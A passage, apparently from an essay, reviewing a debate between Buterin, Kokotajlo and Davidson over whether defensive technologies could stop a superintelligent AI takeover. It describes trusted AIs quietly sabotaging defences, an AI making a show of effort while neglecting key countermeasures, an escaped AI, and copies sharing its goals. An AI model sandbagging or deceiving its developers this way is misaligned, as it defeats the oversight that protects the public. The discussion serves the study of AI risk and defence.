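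He starts with the biological weapons that kill almost everyone in the story. He suggests that cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, they would cut it by a factor of 18. Someone with measles infects about 15 others if nobody is immune. With all three defences, that would fall to 15 / 18, or about 0.8, and the outbreak would die out.

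Buterin thinks computer security favours defenders in the long run, because developers with a superhuman bug-finder can use it before they release their software. To protect people against persuasion, he wants them to have a loyal AI that runs on their own device. Someone targeted by a superintelligent persuader would then have an adviser only slightly less intelligent than the persuader.

An already powerful AI might decide not to attack if the attack had a good chance of even partly failing, so the defenders wouldn't have to win outright. Buterin admits that his plan needs local authorities the AI doesn't control, defences it can't hack all at once and a public that still wants to defend itself. He also says many of the measures would be unrealistic on a short timescale in today's world, and that his argument gets stronger the later superintelligence arrives.

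The most serious reply is that AI would develop the defences. A reader commenting on Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) pointed out that all the best AIs in the scenario are on the same side. If better air filters would hinder a takeover, those AIs could fail to invent them or design bad ones. More AI companies might not help much, because they would all train their models in similar ways on similar data.

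Kokotajlo agrees that a friendly superintelligence could prepare against any particular attack, but he doubts one would exist in time. He fears that friendly AIs six months behind the leader would lose. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of each other, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months.

Tom Davidson of Forethought answered that six months may not matter much, since both sides would need years to roll out anything physical. He also thinks an AI that held back good ideas would risk giving itself away, because its developers could ask human experts for their best 50 ideas and check whether the AI had missed any. Kokotajlo replied that people rarely agree on which omissions are suspicious. An AI could make a show of working on many defences while neglecting the few that would stop it.

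Both replies apply to an AI that its developers trust, like Agent-5. Buterin's argument is stronger when the AI has escaped. Once its developers discovered the escape, they would know they couldn't trust it, and they would still have far more chips than it did. Hugging Face has already shown that defenders can use AI to analyse an AI's attack within hours. Software fixes could go out in days or weeks, but given the physical delays Davidson describes, new air filters would come too late if the window were much shorter than several years.

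The defenders' hardest problem might be choosing which AI to use against the escaped one. If the escaped AI was a copy of their best model, the other copies in their data centres might share its goals. An older model would be safer to rely on, but it would be less capable than the AI it had to find and outwit.
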